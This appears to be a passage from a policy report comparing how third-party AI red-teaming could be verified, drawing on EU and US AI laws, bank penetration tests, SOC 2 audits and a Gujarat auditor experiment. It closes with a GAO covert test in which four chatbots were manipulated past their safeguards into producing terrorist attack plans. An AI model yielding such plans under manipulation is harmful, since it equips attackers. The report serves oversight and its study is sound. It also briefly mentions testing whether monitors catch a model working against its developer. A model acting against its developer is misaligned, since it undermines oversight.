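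The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

An earlier draft of the law included a California State Assembly committee's proposal for annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law does not require them.

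New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that text with wording close to California's. Developers will have to disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but they will not have to hire any.

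### Federal promises and bills

No federal law requires outside tests of AI models. The White House issued a voluntary framework in 2026 and later reached an accord with developers. Such promises can still have an effect, since OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling the accord. But they do not let a regulator fine a developer that breaks them.

The FRONTIER Act is still only a proposal, as is a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September. The Schatz-Warner bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At that rate, a four-day violation would cost as much as California's maximum penalty.

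The table compares the European and state rules. It leaves out the federal framework, accord and bills because none of them creates a legal duty.

| | EU Code of Practice | The Commission's own tests | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an outsider test? | Yes, with two exceptions | If the Commission decides to appoint experts | No |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer chooses and provides resources | The Commission | The developer, if it wants a test |
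| Is there accreditation? | No, only suggested qualifications | No, the Commission sets selection criteria | No |
| Can the regulator see the raw materials? | Random samples, and more on request | Yes | Not routinely |
| Must the method be repeatable? | Yes, but not by the public | No explicit rule | No |
| Must the developer fix findings? | Only if it judges the risk unacceptable | The Commission can demand measures | No |

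### What 200 hours without a jailbreak would count for

Suppose a large developer hires a vendor to attack a new model before its release in Europe and California. The vendor reports "no serious jailbreak found in 200 hours".

In Europe, the AI Office would first need to know whether the vendor was independent and which of the four risks it had tested. If the vendor had tested only whether the model would help with biological weapons, the developer would still need outside tests for the other three risks. The Office would also learn how the vendor had spent the 200 hours. One person working eight-hour days would take 25 business days, which is more than the Code's guideline of 20. Five people could finish in a week, but they might not have time to look into the model's more unusual answers.

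The Office could then ask for the vendor's transcripts and its definition of "serious". The transcripts would show how many attempts the vendor made and how varied they were, which the Office would need to estimate an upper limit on the success rate.

The report would become one piece of evidence in the developer's argument that the risk was acceptable. It does not count as a pass under the Code, and even full adherence to the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act. The Office could reject the developer's argument or run its own test. European readers might see only a sentence in the published summary.

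In California, the developer could put the same sentence in its system card and mention that an outside vendor had taken part. The state would not routinely check the vendor's qualifications, receive its report or ask how many attempts it had made. The sentence would help the developer meet its duty to disclose, but it would not count under the law as evidence that the model is safe.

Publishing the sentence would still create some legal risk. If the vendor had found two ways to get help with a biological weapon and the developer published the sentence anyway, the attorney general could sue over a false statement. A sentence that was true but left out that the vendor had tested only in English would be much harder to challenge. The attorney general would also have to find out about the problem, most likely from someone at the developer or the vendor.

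### Too little checking, or too much

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law accepts too much on trust and that, without strong third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce it only in flagrant cases. The group quotes the expert report that the law was meant to implement. That report used the tobacco industry to show that companies can mislead the public despite the evidence, and it called for independent verification. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also asks whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risks.

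The criticism is convincing about vendors' reports, since the law treats careful and careless reports alike. It also applies to the European Code, but less strongly. The developer chooses the testers there too, and it writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can check its work, though only as often as its staff and budget allow.

Compulsory testing could instead protect the testing firms that already dominate. If every leading developer had to hire an outside tester next year, the few established firms would have guaranteed customers. The Code's suggested qualifications also favour them, because a new firm is less likely to have a widely used test or three years' experience. The California committee evidently worried about the supply of auditors when it delayed its audits until 2030.

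Developers face a similar problem, because a test does not cost less for a smaller company. A $1 million test would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer at California's $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Neither share would put a developer out of business, but the same test would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $5 million. The Code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help with outside testing, and California's threshold exempts them from the main duties of the state's law. These provisions address the objection about small developers better than the one about small testing firms.

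The danger that secrets will leak is harder to dismiss. The AI Office will hold unredacted reports from many of the leading developers, possibly with samples of dangerous answers, which makes it an obvious target for spies. The Act requires officials and experts to keep this material confidential, but that does not protect it from hackers. Keeping the most dangerous samples on the developer's premises and letting officials read them there would reduce the risk.

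Secrecy also creates a problem for developers when the Commission runs the tests. A developer facing a fine because of a private test will want to check the test, but the Commission will not want to reveal questions it hopes to reuse. The implementing regulation offers a partial solution by letting the developer name outside lawyers and technical experts, who can normally read the unredacted documents on the Commission's file but may not pass them on to the developer. Their right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation does not specify whether private test questions count as internal.

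## Penetration testing: how banks and card companies make private tests count

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important banks and other financial firms to undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years. Testers attack the firm's live systems using the methods of criminals or hostile states that might plausibly target it. The public never sees the report, but a supervisor follows the test from the first plan to the repairs.

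The idea came from Britain, where regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework* described it as the first of its kind led by a central bank. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* page. DORA's detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), follow TIBER-EU closely and make its main steps compulsory.

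### From the scope to the attestation

A European test begins with a list of the bank's critical functions, such as processing payments. The bank must give a reason for leaving any of them out, and the test authority must approve the scope. In Britain, the regulator proposes a scope first, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. The bank then suggests which systems to attack, and the two agree on what the attackers will try to do, such as stealing data or stopping a service. This makes it harder for a bank to keep its weakest system out of the test, although it still knows its systems better than the regulator does.

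A research firm then studies who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it, including staff passwords and information for sale on criminal websites. The bank selects at least three attack scenarios, and only one of them may involve a speculative threat.

The attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks. The staff who defend the bank's network don't know about it, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the few insiders who do know can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can still test the later stages of the attack.

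Within four weeks of the end of the test, the testers must report which methods worked or failed, which targets they reached or missed, and every leg-up they received. NeuralTrust's account of its GPT-5 jailbreak, by contrast, omitted the number of failed conversations. The defenders write their own report, matching the bank's log entries to each step of the attack, and the two teams replay the attack together. The supervisor therefore has accounts of the same events from two opposing teams.

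Regulators don't need every technical detail of a penetration test. The Bank of England tells banks to remove staff names, server names and commands from the test report before sharing it. The regulator could not repeat the attack from such a report, but it has agreed the scope, reviewed the plan, received regular updates and questioned the testers afterwards. The testers also say what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources, which helps the regulator interpret failed attacks.

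The bank must then submit a repair plan. For each weakness, the European rules require it to explain the cause, the remedy, who is responsible, the expected completion date, and the risk of doing nothing. British regulators track the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer if necessary.

Finally, the European authority issues an attestation that gives the dates of the test, the functions it covered, any that the testers left out, the number of days of active testing, and whether the bank used its own staff as testers. It contains no findings. It confirms that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure, and lets authorities in other EU countries accept the test without repeating it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the largest banks under the ECB's supervision, warns that a bank may not get an attestation if, for example, its defenders find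 out about the test.

### Who may attack a bank

The bank chooses and pays the testers, as an AI developer does, but the European authority can veto its choice. An outside team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. DORA also requires testers to be insured against misconduct and negligence, and to be either certified by an accreditation body or committed to a formal code of conduct.

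CBEST is stricter about accreditation. The Bank of England accredits the testing companies, which must also belong to CREST, an industry body that examines individual testers and handles complaints. A bank must tell CREST if the testers try to manipulate the results, and the testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has warned its defenders, excluded weak systems or pressed for a favourable report. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, by contrast, a tester could not publish the terms of its contract.

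The British government's National Cyber Security Centre runs a separate scheme called CHECK, which approves companies to test the systems of public bodies and critical infrastructure. The people who lead those tests must hold recognised qualifications.

Accreditation shows that testers have passed an exam and have something to lose if they misbehave, but not how hard they worked on a particular bank. Public guides to testing methods have a similar limit. Special Publication 800-115, from the American standards agency NIST, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Practitioners wrote the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which has seven stages. A client can use either guide to notice that a tester skipped a stage, but both leave the choice of attacks largely to the tester, so two teams can follow the same guide and find different flaws.

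### What the public learns

The public gets only pooled results. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Common weaknesses included passwords in spreadsheets and help desks that did not properly check who was contacting them. The report omits the number of failed tactics, so readers can't calculate a success rate. They also can't tell which bank had which weakness, but other banks can learn from the list.

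American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts these live attacks with the discussion-based exercises that American regulators encourage. It adds that important British institutions still get the basics wrong more than ten years after CBEST began, so compulsory tests evidently find such problems without preventing them. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls the tests "limited point in time assessments" and thinks banks should combine them with automated checks of their own.

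### The payment-card standard

Shops, payment processors and others that handle card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS), a private standard that card companies enforce through contracts. The current version is 4.0.1 (2024).

The standard requires each company to document its testing method. SECURITM's *Requirement 11.4*, a copy of the rule, says the method must cover attacks from inside and outside the network and consider threats and weaknesses from the previous 12 months. The company must keep the results of its tests and repairs for at least 12 months so that an assessor can examine them. Affordable Pentesting, a testing company, lists NIST's guide as one acceptable basis for the method.

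The company must test at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change, according to WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*. The tester may be an employee, but not one responsible for the systems being tested. Synack's *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Requirements* adds that the company must fix exploitable flaws and then retest to confirm the fixes.

PCI DSS also requires automated scans of internet-facing systems at least every three months. These scans have a public pass mark. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* explains that a company passes only if it has fixed every flaw that scores above 3.9 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale from 0 to 10. Penetration tests have no such pass mark, and each company documents how it assesses the risk from the testers' findings.

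The three schemes compare as follows:

| | DORA and TIBER-EU | CBEST | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often? | At least every three years, unless the authority changes this | When the regulator asks, or by agreement | Every 12 months and after significant changes |
| Who sets the scope? | The bank, with the authority's approval | The regulator and the bank together | The company, within the standard's rules |
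| Who tests? | Outsiders for the largest banks; others may use staff for two tests in three | Accredited outside companies | Outsiders or independent employees |
| How long is the attack? | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | No minimum |
| Who follows up? | The supervisor | The regulator | The company, which must retest |

### Do two testers find the same flaws?

Judging by research on similar work, a single penetration test often misses flaws. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known weaknesses. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewing code is different from attacking a running system, however. Austin and Williams (2011), in *One Technique Is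 Not Enough*, compared four methods, three of them forms of penetration testing, on two electronic health record systems. Almost no individual flaw turned up under more than one method.

Neither study shows how often two experienced firms would agree about the same bank. Measuring that would require several firms to attack the bank separately, which would be expensive, and the bank would probably keep the results private.

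Where two teams have tested the same system, a technique from ecology called capture-recapture can estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose one tester finds 20 flaws in an insurer's website. A second tester, working separately, finds 15, of which 5 are also on the first tester's list. The second tester has found a quarter of the first tester's 20 flaws. If that is also the share of all flaws that the second tester found, 15 is a quarter of the total:

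estimated total = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60.

Together the testers have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, or half the estimated total. This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The testers work independently.
- Every flaw is equally easy to find.
- The website doesn't change between the two tests.
- All the reported flaws are real, and someone can tell when two reports describe the same one.

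The second assumption is the least realistic. Suppose the website has 100 flaws, and each tester has a 75% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 80 hard ones. On average, each tester would find 19 flaws, with 11 or 12 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 32. Together, the testers would have found about a quarter of the flaws but would think they had found more than four-fifths.

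The estimate can also be far too high. If one tester specialises in login pages and the other in databases, they will have few findings in common even if together they have found nearly every flaw. Small numbers add further uncertainty. In the original example, an overlap of 3 flaws instead of 5 would raise the estimate to 100, and an overlap of 7 would lower it to 43.

AI red teams would have particular trouble deciding which findings are the same flaw. The 63 near-copies of one template in Gray Swan's agent competition could count as 63 flaws or as one, and the choice would greatly change the estimate.

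### Why a model is harder to repair

Suppose a penetration tester changes a number in the address of a web page and sees another customer's insurance claim. An engineer can find where a permission check is missing, add one and repeat the request. If the server rejects the request, it will normally keep doing so until someone changes the system.

The insurer can make the same kind of repair if its chatbot reveals other customers' claims. Once the chatbot can no longer retrieve those claims, the wording of the attack doesn't matter. But when a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the knowledge is in the model itself. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but usually can't find and correct the part that caused the failure.

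Retesting is also less conclusive. Suppose a jailbreak worked in 10% of attempts before the repair. Ten refusals in a row afterwards would prove little, because they would occur 35% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. It takes 29 in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the developer has tested only one wording, and another may still work. The problem can also return in a later model, as it did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

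AI developers and red-teaming vendors also have no agreed scale for rating how serious a failure is, whether a chatbot recommends a competitor or helps someone make a nerve agent. Penetration testers can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has a public formula that includes how difficult an attack is and how much damage it does, though experts can still disagree about a score.

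Bank testers also attack people, which makes their work more like testing a model. An employee who ignores one fraudulent email may answer the next, and training reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The Bank of England therefore recommends measures that limit the damage, such as a second login check and barriers between parts of the network. AI developers can likewise assume that some jailbreaks will work and restrict what a model can access.

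### What AI testing could borrow

The practice of approving a test's scope in advance would be easy to apply to AI. A bank's supervisor can object to the scope before the simulated attack begins. The EU's AI Office normally sees a developer's tests only around the time of a model's release, when it is too late to ask for better ones before release. It would need enough staff to review the scope of tests for every major model in advance.

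The attestation would also work for AI red-teaming, and it would be more useful if developers published it. It could give the model version, the risks covered, the number of days of testing, the testers' access and whether the developer's own staff took part. Readers could then tell ten minutes of testing from six weeks without seeing any prompts. The full report could go to the regulator and, like bank reports, include failed attacks and any help the testers received.

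Developers could check their own monitoring with exercises kept secret from the monitoring staff, as in the bank tests. Apollo Research is already assessing whether OpenAI would notice a model working against the company. A secret exercise would show how the staff respond on an ordinary day, which a review of their software can't.

The duty to report manipulation would require a body to receive the reports. The AI Office could take that role in Europe, but no AI body yet combines exams, enforceable rules and a complaints process as CREST does. An exam on particular jailbreaks would soon be out of date, so it would make more sense to test skills that last longer, such as counting attempts properly and measuring a judge's errors.

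The same timetable would not work for AI models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a test every three years would miss most models, and a 12-week attack could outlast the version under test. The PCI DSS rule of testing after every significant change fits better, but someone would have to define "significant". Changing only a model's hidden instructions can change the results a great deal, as in SPLX's test of GPT-5.

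Pooled reports would be difficult for AI too. The Bank of England can pool findings from 13 institutions without identifying them because Britain has many banks, insurers and asset managers. But so few companies build the leading AI models that readers could often guess which company a finding described.

Regulators would also have to change what counts as a finished repair. A bank can close a finding when a retest shows that the flaw is gone. For a jailbreak, the developer could instead report the success rate before and after the repair, along with the number of attempts. It would do this for both the original prompt and new wordings written by someone who had not seen the fix. The finding would stay open, and the developer would repeat the measurement for each new version of the model.

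## SOC 2 reports and other audits paid for by the audited company

A supervisor follows a bank's penetration test from the plan to the repairs. Most software companies have no such supervisor, so a business that wants to know whether a supplier will protect its data usually asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The supplier hires and pays an accounting firm to examine its security.

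### How a SOC 2 report works

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, writes the SOC 2 criteria. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, a guide from the audit firm Linford & Co, lists five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, so a company can hold a valid report that doesn't cover privacy.

The company describes its system and its controls, the measures it takes to meet the criteria, such as cancelling the accounts of staff who leave. The accountants examine these controls and sign an opinion. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* presents the work as a service from certified public accountants. Linford & Co warns that a report without a signed opinion from such a firm is not a SOC 2 report, and mentions a vendor that had written its own report and was passing it off as real.

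A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date and does not establish whether they operated effectively. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, the auditor concluded that on 1 August 2025 the controls on one of METR's software platforms were suitably designed to meet its commitments, "if its controls operated effectively".

A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, the length of which varies. The report from Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own company, covers a year, while the one from ATPI (2025), a travel company, covers three months. If both companies reviewed their staff's access every quarter, the first auditor would have four reviews to examine and the second only one. Auditors also work from samples. If an auditor picks 25 former employees at random and finds that the company cancelled every account on time, the company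 could still have failed to do so for up to 11% of departures, at 95% confidence.

The METR report is "intended solely" for METR's management, users of the platform and a few other groups. METR has put it on its website anyway, but many companies show theirs only to customers who sign a nondisclosure agreement.

An AI tester's SOC 2 report helps a developer decide whether to trust the tester with an unreleased model, but it is not evidence that the tester's evaluations are any good. When a red-teaming vendor displays a SOC 2 badge next to its attack success rates, an outside auditor has checked the vendor's security but not those rates.

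### The allegations against Delve

Companies preparing for a SOC 2 examination have to collect a lot of evidence, and several start-ups sell software to automate this. Two students founded one of these start-ups, Delve, after dropping out of MIT in 2023. Delve reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the start-up programme Y Combinator, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

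On 19 March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company Delve faked its customers' compliance by producing false evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them, and using audit firms that approved reports without checking them. The Tech describes the writer as a former client. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which treats the allegations as fact, adds that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error.

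Delve denied it. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that doesn't conduct audits or issue reports. In a second statement, Delve said an attacker had bought its product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used the data in a smear campaign. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes Delve's claim that it has "never signed an audit report".

This defence doesn't fully answer the accusation, because DeepDelver alleged that Delve wrote conclusions for other firms to sign. But the similarity between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because SOC 2 reports follow standard wording. The unrelated Prog Leasing and ATPI reports, for example, share whole sentences apart from names and dates. Even a shared typing error could come from a template. Evidence that the auditors recorded identical test results for companies with different systems,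 or had no records of testing at all, would be much more damaging.

Delve confirmed in its second statement that the leaked spreadsheet was its own list for tracking audits, though the two sides disagree about what it shows. Y Combinator dropped the company. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free new audits and penetration tests, and apologised for growing too fast and falling short of its own standard. The apology was not an admission of fraud. WeMoral also mentions a class action, and Fortune (2026) still described the claims against Delve as allegations in May.

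Customers could not wait for the dispute to end. Scape, which used Delve, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and work independently of Delve. That may well be true, but a SOC 2 report is supposed to save customers from relying on a supplier's word. IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be legally liable.

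### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

A single scandal such as the Delve affair can't show how much client payment distorts audits in general. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing how auditors were hired and paid made their reports more accurate.

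Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire auditors, who measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards that people now propose for AI testing. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

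The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges that could not audit these plants themselves made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
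- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked some of those plants near the end of the second year to measure how accurate audits were under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported that 73% of the plants were just below the limit, compared with 19% in the rechecks. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

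The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, which cut the rate of false reports to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants in the new system. Better firms joining the experiment therefore cannot fully explain the improvement.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Honest reports gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but had little effect on plants that expected only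 a warning letter.

Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks. The auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. But it began for all of them at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still not take the readings.

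They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the people doing the rechecks might also have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted a seal

The payment system can also affect who asks for a certificate. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular websites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites, signed up for their emails and tested their downloads. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper.

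SiteAdvisor's data showed that 94.6% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of those without one. A site with a seal was thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide are the most eager to buy a seal, and doesn't argue that the seal made sites worse. A famous shop gains little from a seal, but a site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses may gain a lot, and it can get one if the certifier doesn't check carefully.

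A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 1.7 in 1,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal and 3.8 in 1,000 untrustworthy ones did. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier with this kind of business earns money for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. BBBOnLine's competing privacy seal had stricter checks, and 284 of its 287 sites (99%) were trustworthy, though the group was too small to rule out chance. The stricter process was slow, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

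TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful site had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This criticism is reasonable, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies in the paper that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so SiteAdvisor's ratings measured what mattered to them.

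In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case alleging that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each recertification it allegedly skipped. The FTC approved the final order in March 2015, which bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

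### Certificates and insurance for AI agents

Companies can now buy similar certificates for AI agents. One standard, AIUC-1, comes from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). A business that sells an agent hires an outside auditor to check the agent against the standard, which also calls for repeated technical tests, including jailbreak attempts. AIUC arranges insurance for agents that earn a certificate. The requirements are public, but a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which attacks the testers tried or how many worked.

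As with SOC 2, the company being examined pays, but the insurance makes a difference because an insurer that pays for an agent's failures has in effect given a guarantee. TRUSTe told visitors in its terms not to rely on its seals, and Edelman thought certifiers were unlikely to offer guarantees voluntarily.

Suppose a certifier charges $30,000 and carelessly misses a flaw that adds a 2% chance each year of a $3 million claim. A certifier that doesn't share the losses keeps its fee and risks only its reputation. If it also insures the company, the mistake costs it an average of $60,000 a year, so it has a good reason to test properly.

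This incentive has limits. The insurer could charge $60,000 more and leave the flaw alone. If it sells policies on commission and another company pays the claims, it has less to lose from careless testing. It also has no financial reason to worry about harms that nobody claims for, such as bad advice that a customer never traces to the chatbot.

The largest harms are the hardest to cover. A policy that pays up to $5 million costs the insurer the same whether an agent causes $5 million of damage or $5 billion. Insurance should therefore encourage good testing for leaked records and mistaken refunds much more than for help with biological weapons.

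Insurers also normally set prices from years of past claims, but they have little claims history for AI agents and have to rely more on tests, so a bad test leads them to misprice the cover. Prickett (2026), in *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers*, reports that insurers expect multi-million-dollar claims if people sue developers over harm from AI. Recent cases of agents hacking other organisations' systems have increased the concern, both for developers and for the businesses that use their models.

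Adverse selection could return as well, if the businesses with the riskiest agents are the most eager to insure them. This doesn't happen in every insurance market. Edelman cites a study of new drivers in France that found no link between buying more cover and having more accidents. Insurers could help settle the question for AI by publishing the number of certified agents and the claims against them. If certified agents led to as many claims as similar uncertified ones, customers would know that the certificate meant little.

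### Rechecking a jailbreak test

The Gujarat reforms are a better model for AI testing than the insurance, because they don't depend on someone suffering a loss first. Each part has an equivalent in red teaming, but with some difficulties:

| Reform in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | A regulator or fund picks the tester from a qualified list | Few teams can test for some dangers, such as biological weapons |
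| Central payment at a fixed rate | Developers pay into a fund, which pays testers enough for a proper test | The amount of work varies with the model |
| Unannounced rechecks | A second team tests some of the same models | The teams may use different attacks and judges |
| Bonus for accuracy | Testers earn more if the second team confirms their results | No one knows the model's true weaknesses |

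The common fund that Tech Policy Press proposed would supply the central payment, but it might achieve little on its own, since Duflo and colleagues expected higher pay to fail without rechecks.

The rechecks are the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same methods. Emissions vary from day to day, but everyone agreed on the instruments and units. Jailbreak tests have no agreed instrument, so two honest teams can get very different results from the same model.

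Rerunning a vendor's prompts would show whether the vendor invented its figures, as some of the auditors in Gujarat apparently did, but not whether it chose easy or irrelevant prompts.

When a vendor reports that it found nothing, the second team has to attack the model with its own methods. If it finds a serious flaw, the vendor may have been lazy or the second team may have been lucky, so it would be unfair to penalize the vendor for a single miss. Results from many tests could be informative. Suppose that in 30% of tests, a second team finds something that even a careful vendor missed. A careful vendor would then have about a 1 in 200 chance of 12 or more such misses in 20 tests. A vendor with that record has probably been doing poor work.

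It could take years to collect 20 rechecks on one vendor, and the 30% figure would have to come from experience. An agreed set of attacks would make comparisons faster, but developers could train their models to resist those attacks. The second team would also have to work quickly, because a developer can update a model overnight, whereas a plant in Gujarat could not replace its chimney between the audit and the recheck.

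Even honest reports changed plants' behaviour in Gujarat only where the plants had reason to fear penalties from the regulator. In the year before the experiment, the authorities had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants at least once. California's law has no comparable penalty for a developer whose model does badly in an outside test, if the developer reports the result truthfully.

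## The GAO chatbot test and proposals for confidential review

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, doesn't depend on AI companies for fees and has no testing product to sell. In spring 2026 it secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan a terrorist attack, and all four did. GAO released its report in November but withheld the prompts, so the public can't repeat the test, just as it can't repeat a vendor's.

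### One test for each chatbot

In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO describes two scenarios it chose after talking to experts. One was a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO picked the four most-used chatbots, randomly assigned two to each scenario, and called them Platforms A to D in the report. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) dates the tests to April and adds that investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform.

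Every platform resisted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators used common techniques to bypass these safeguards. Each platform produced an attack plan with a method and specific targets in less than 12 hours, and three of the four also suggested when to attack.

GAO then assessed whether the plans would work without carrying them out. It agreed with experts, including a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department, on which parts it could safely check, so some parts presumably went unchecked. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. Investigators also visited sites and, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist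 attacks* (2026), found misplaced roads in one plan and, in another case, high walls that would make the targets hard to see. GAO still judged all four plans viable.

The four companies saw the findings before publication, and the report includes their replies. All four said their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester who lies about the purpose of a request can get harmful content from an AI system, but it disputed the comparison between the models and said it could not verify GAO's findings. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so Anthropic's complaint about verification may be about how much detail it received.

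Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said GAO left out the prompts and the attack "recipes" for safety reasons. GAO also redacted information about the models and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. These omissions do not protect a business. The report is not under copyright, so anyone may reprint it.

### What four successes establish

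If GAO's experts were right about the plans, the test shows that someone could get an attack plan from each of these chatbots in April 2026. One success per chatbot is enough to show this.

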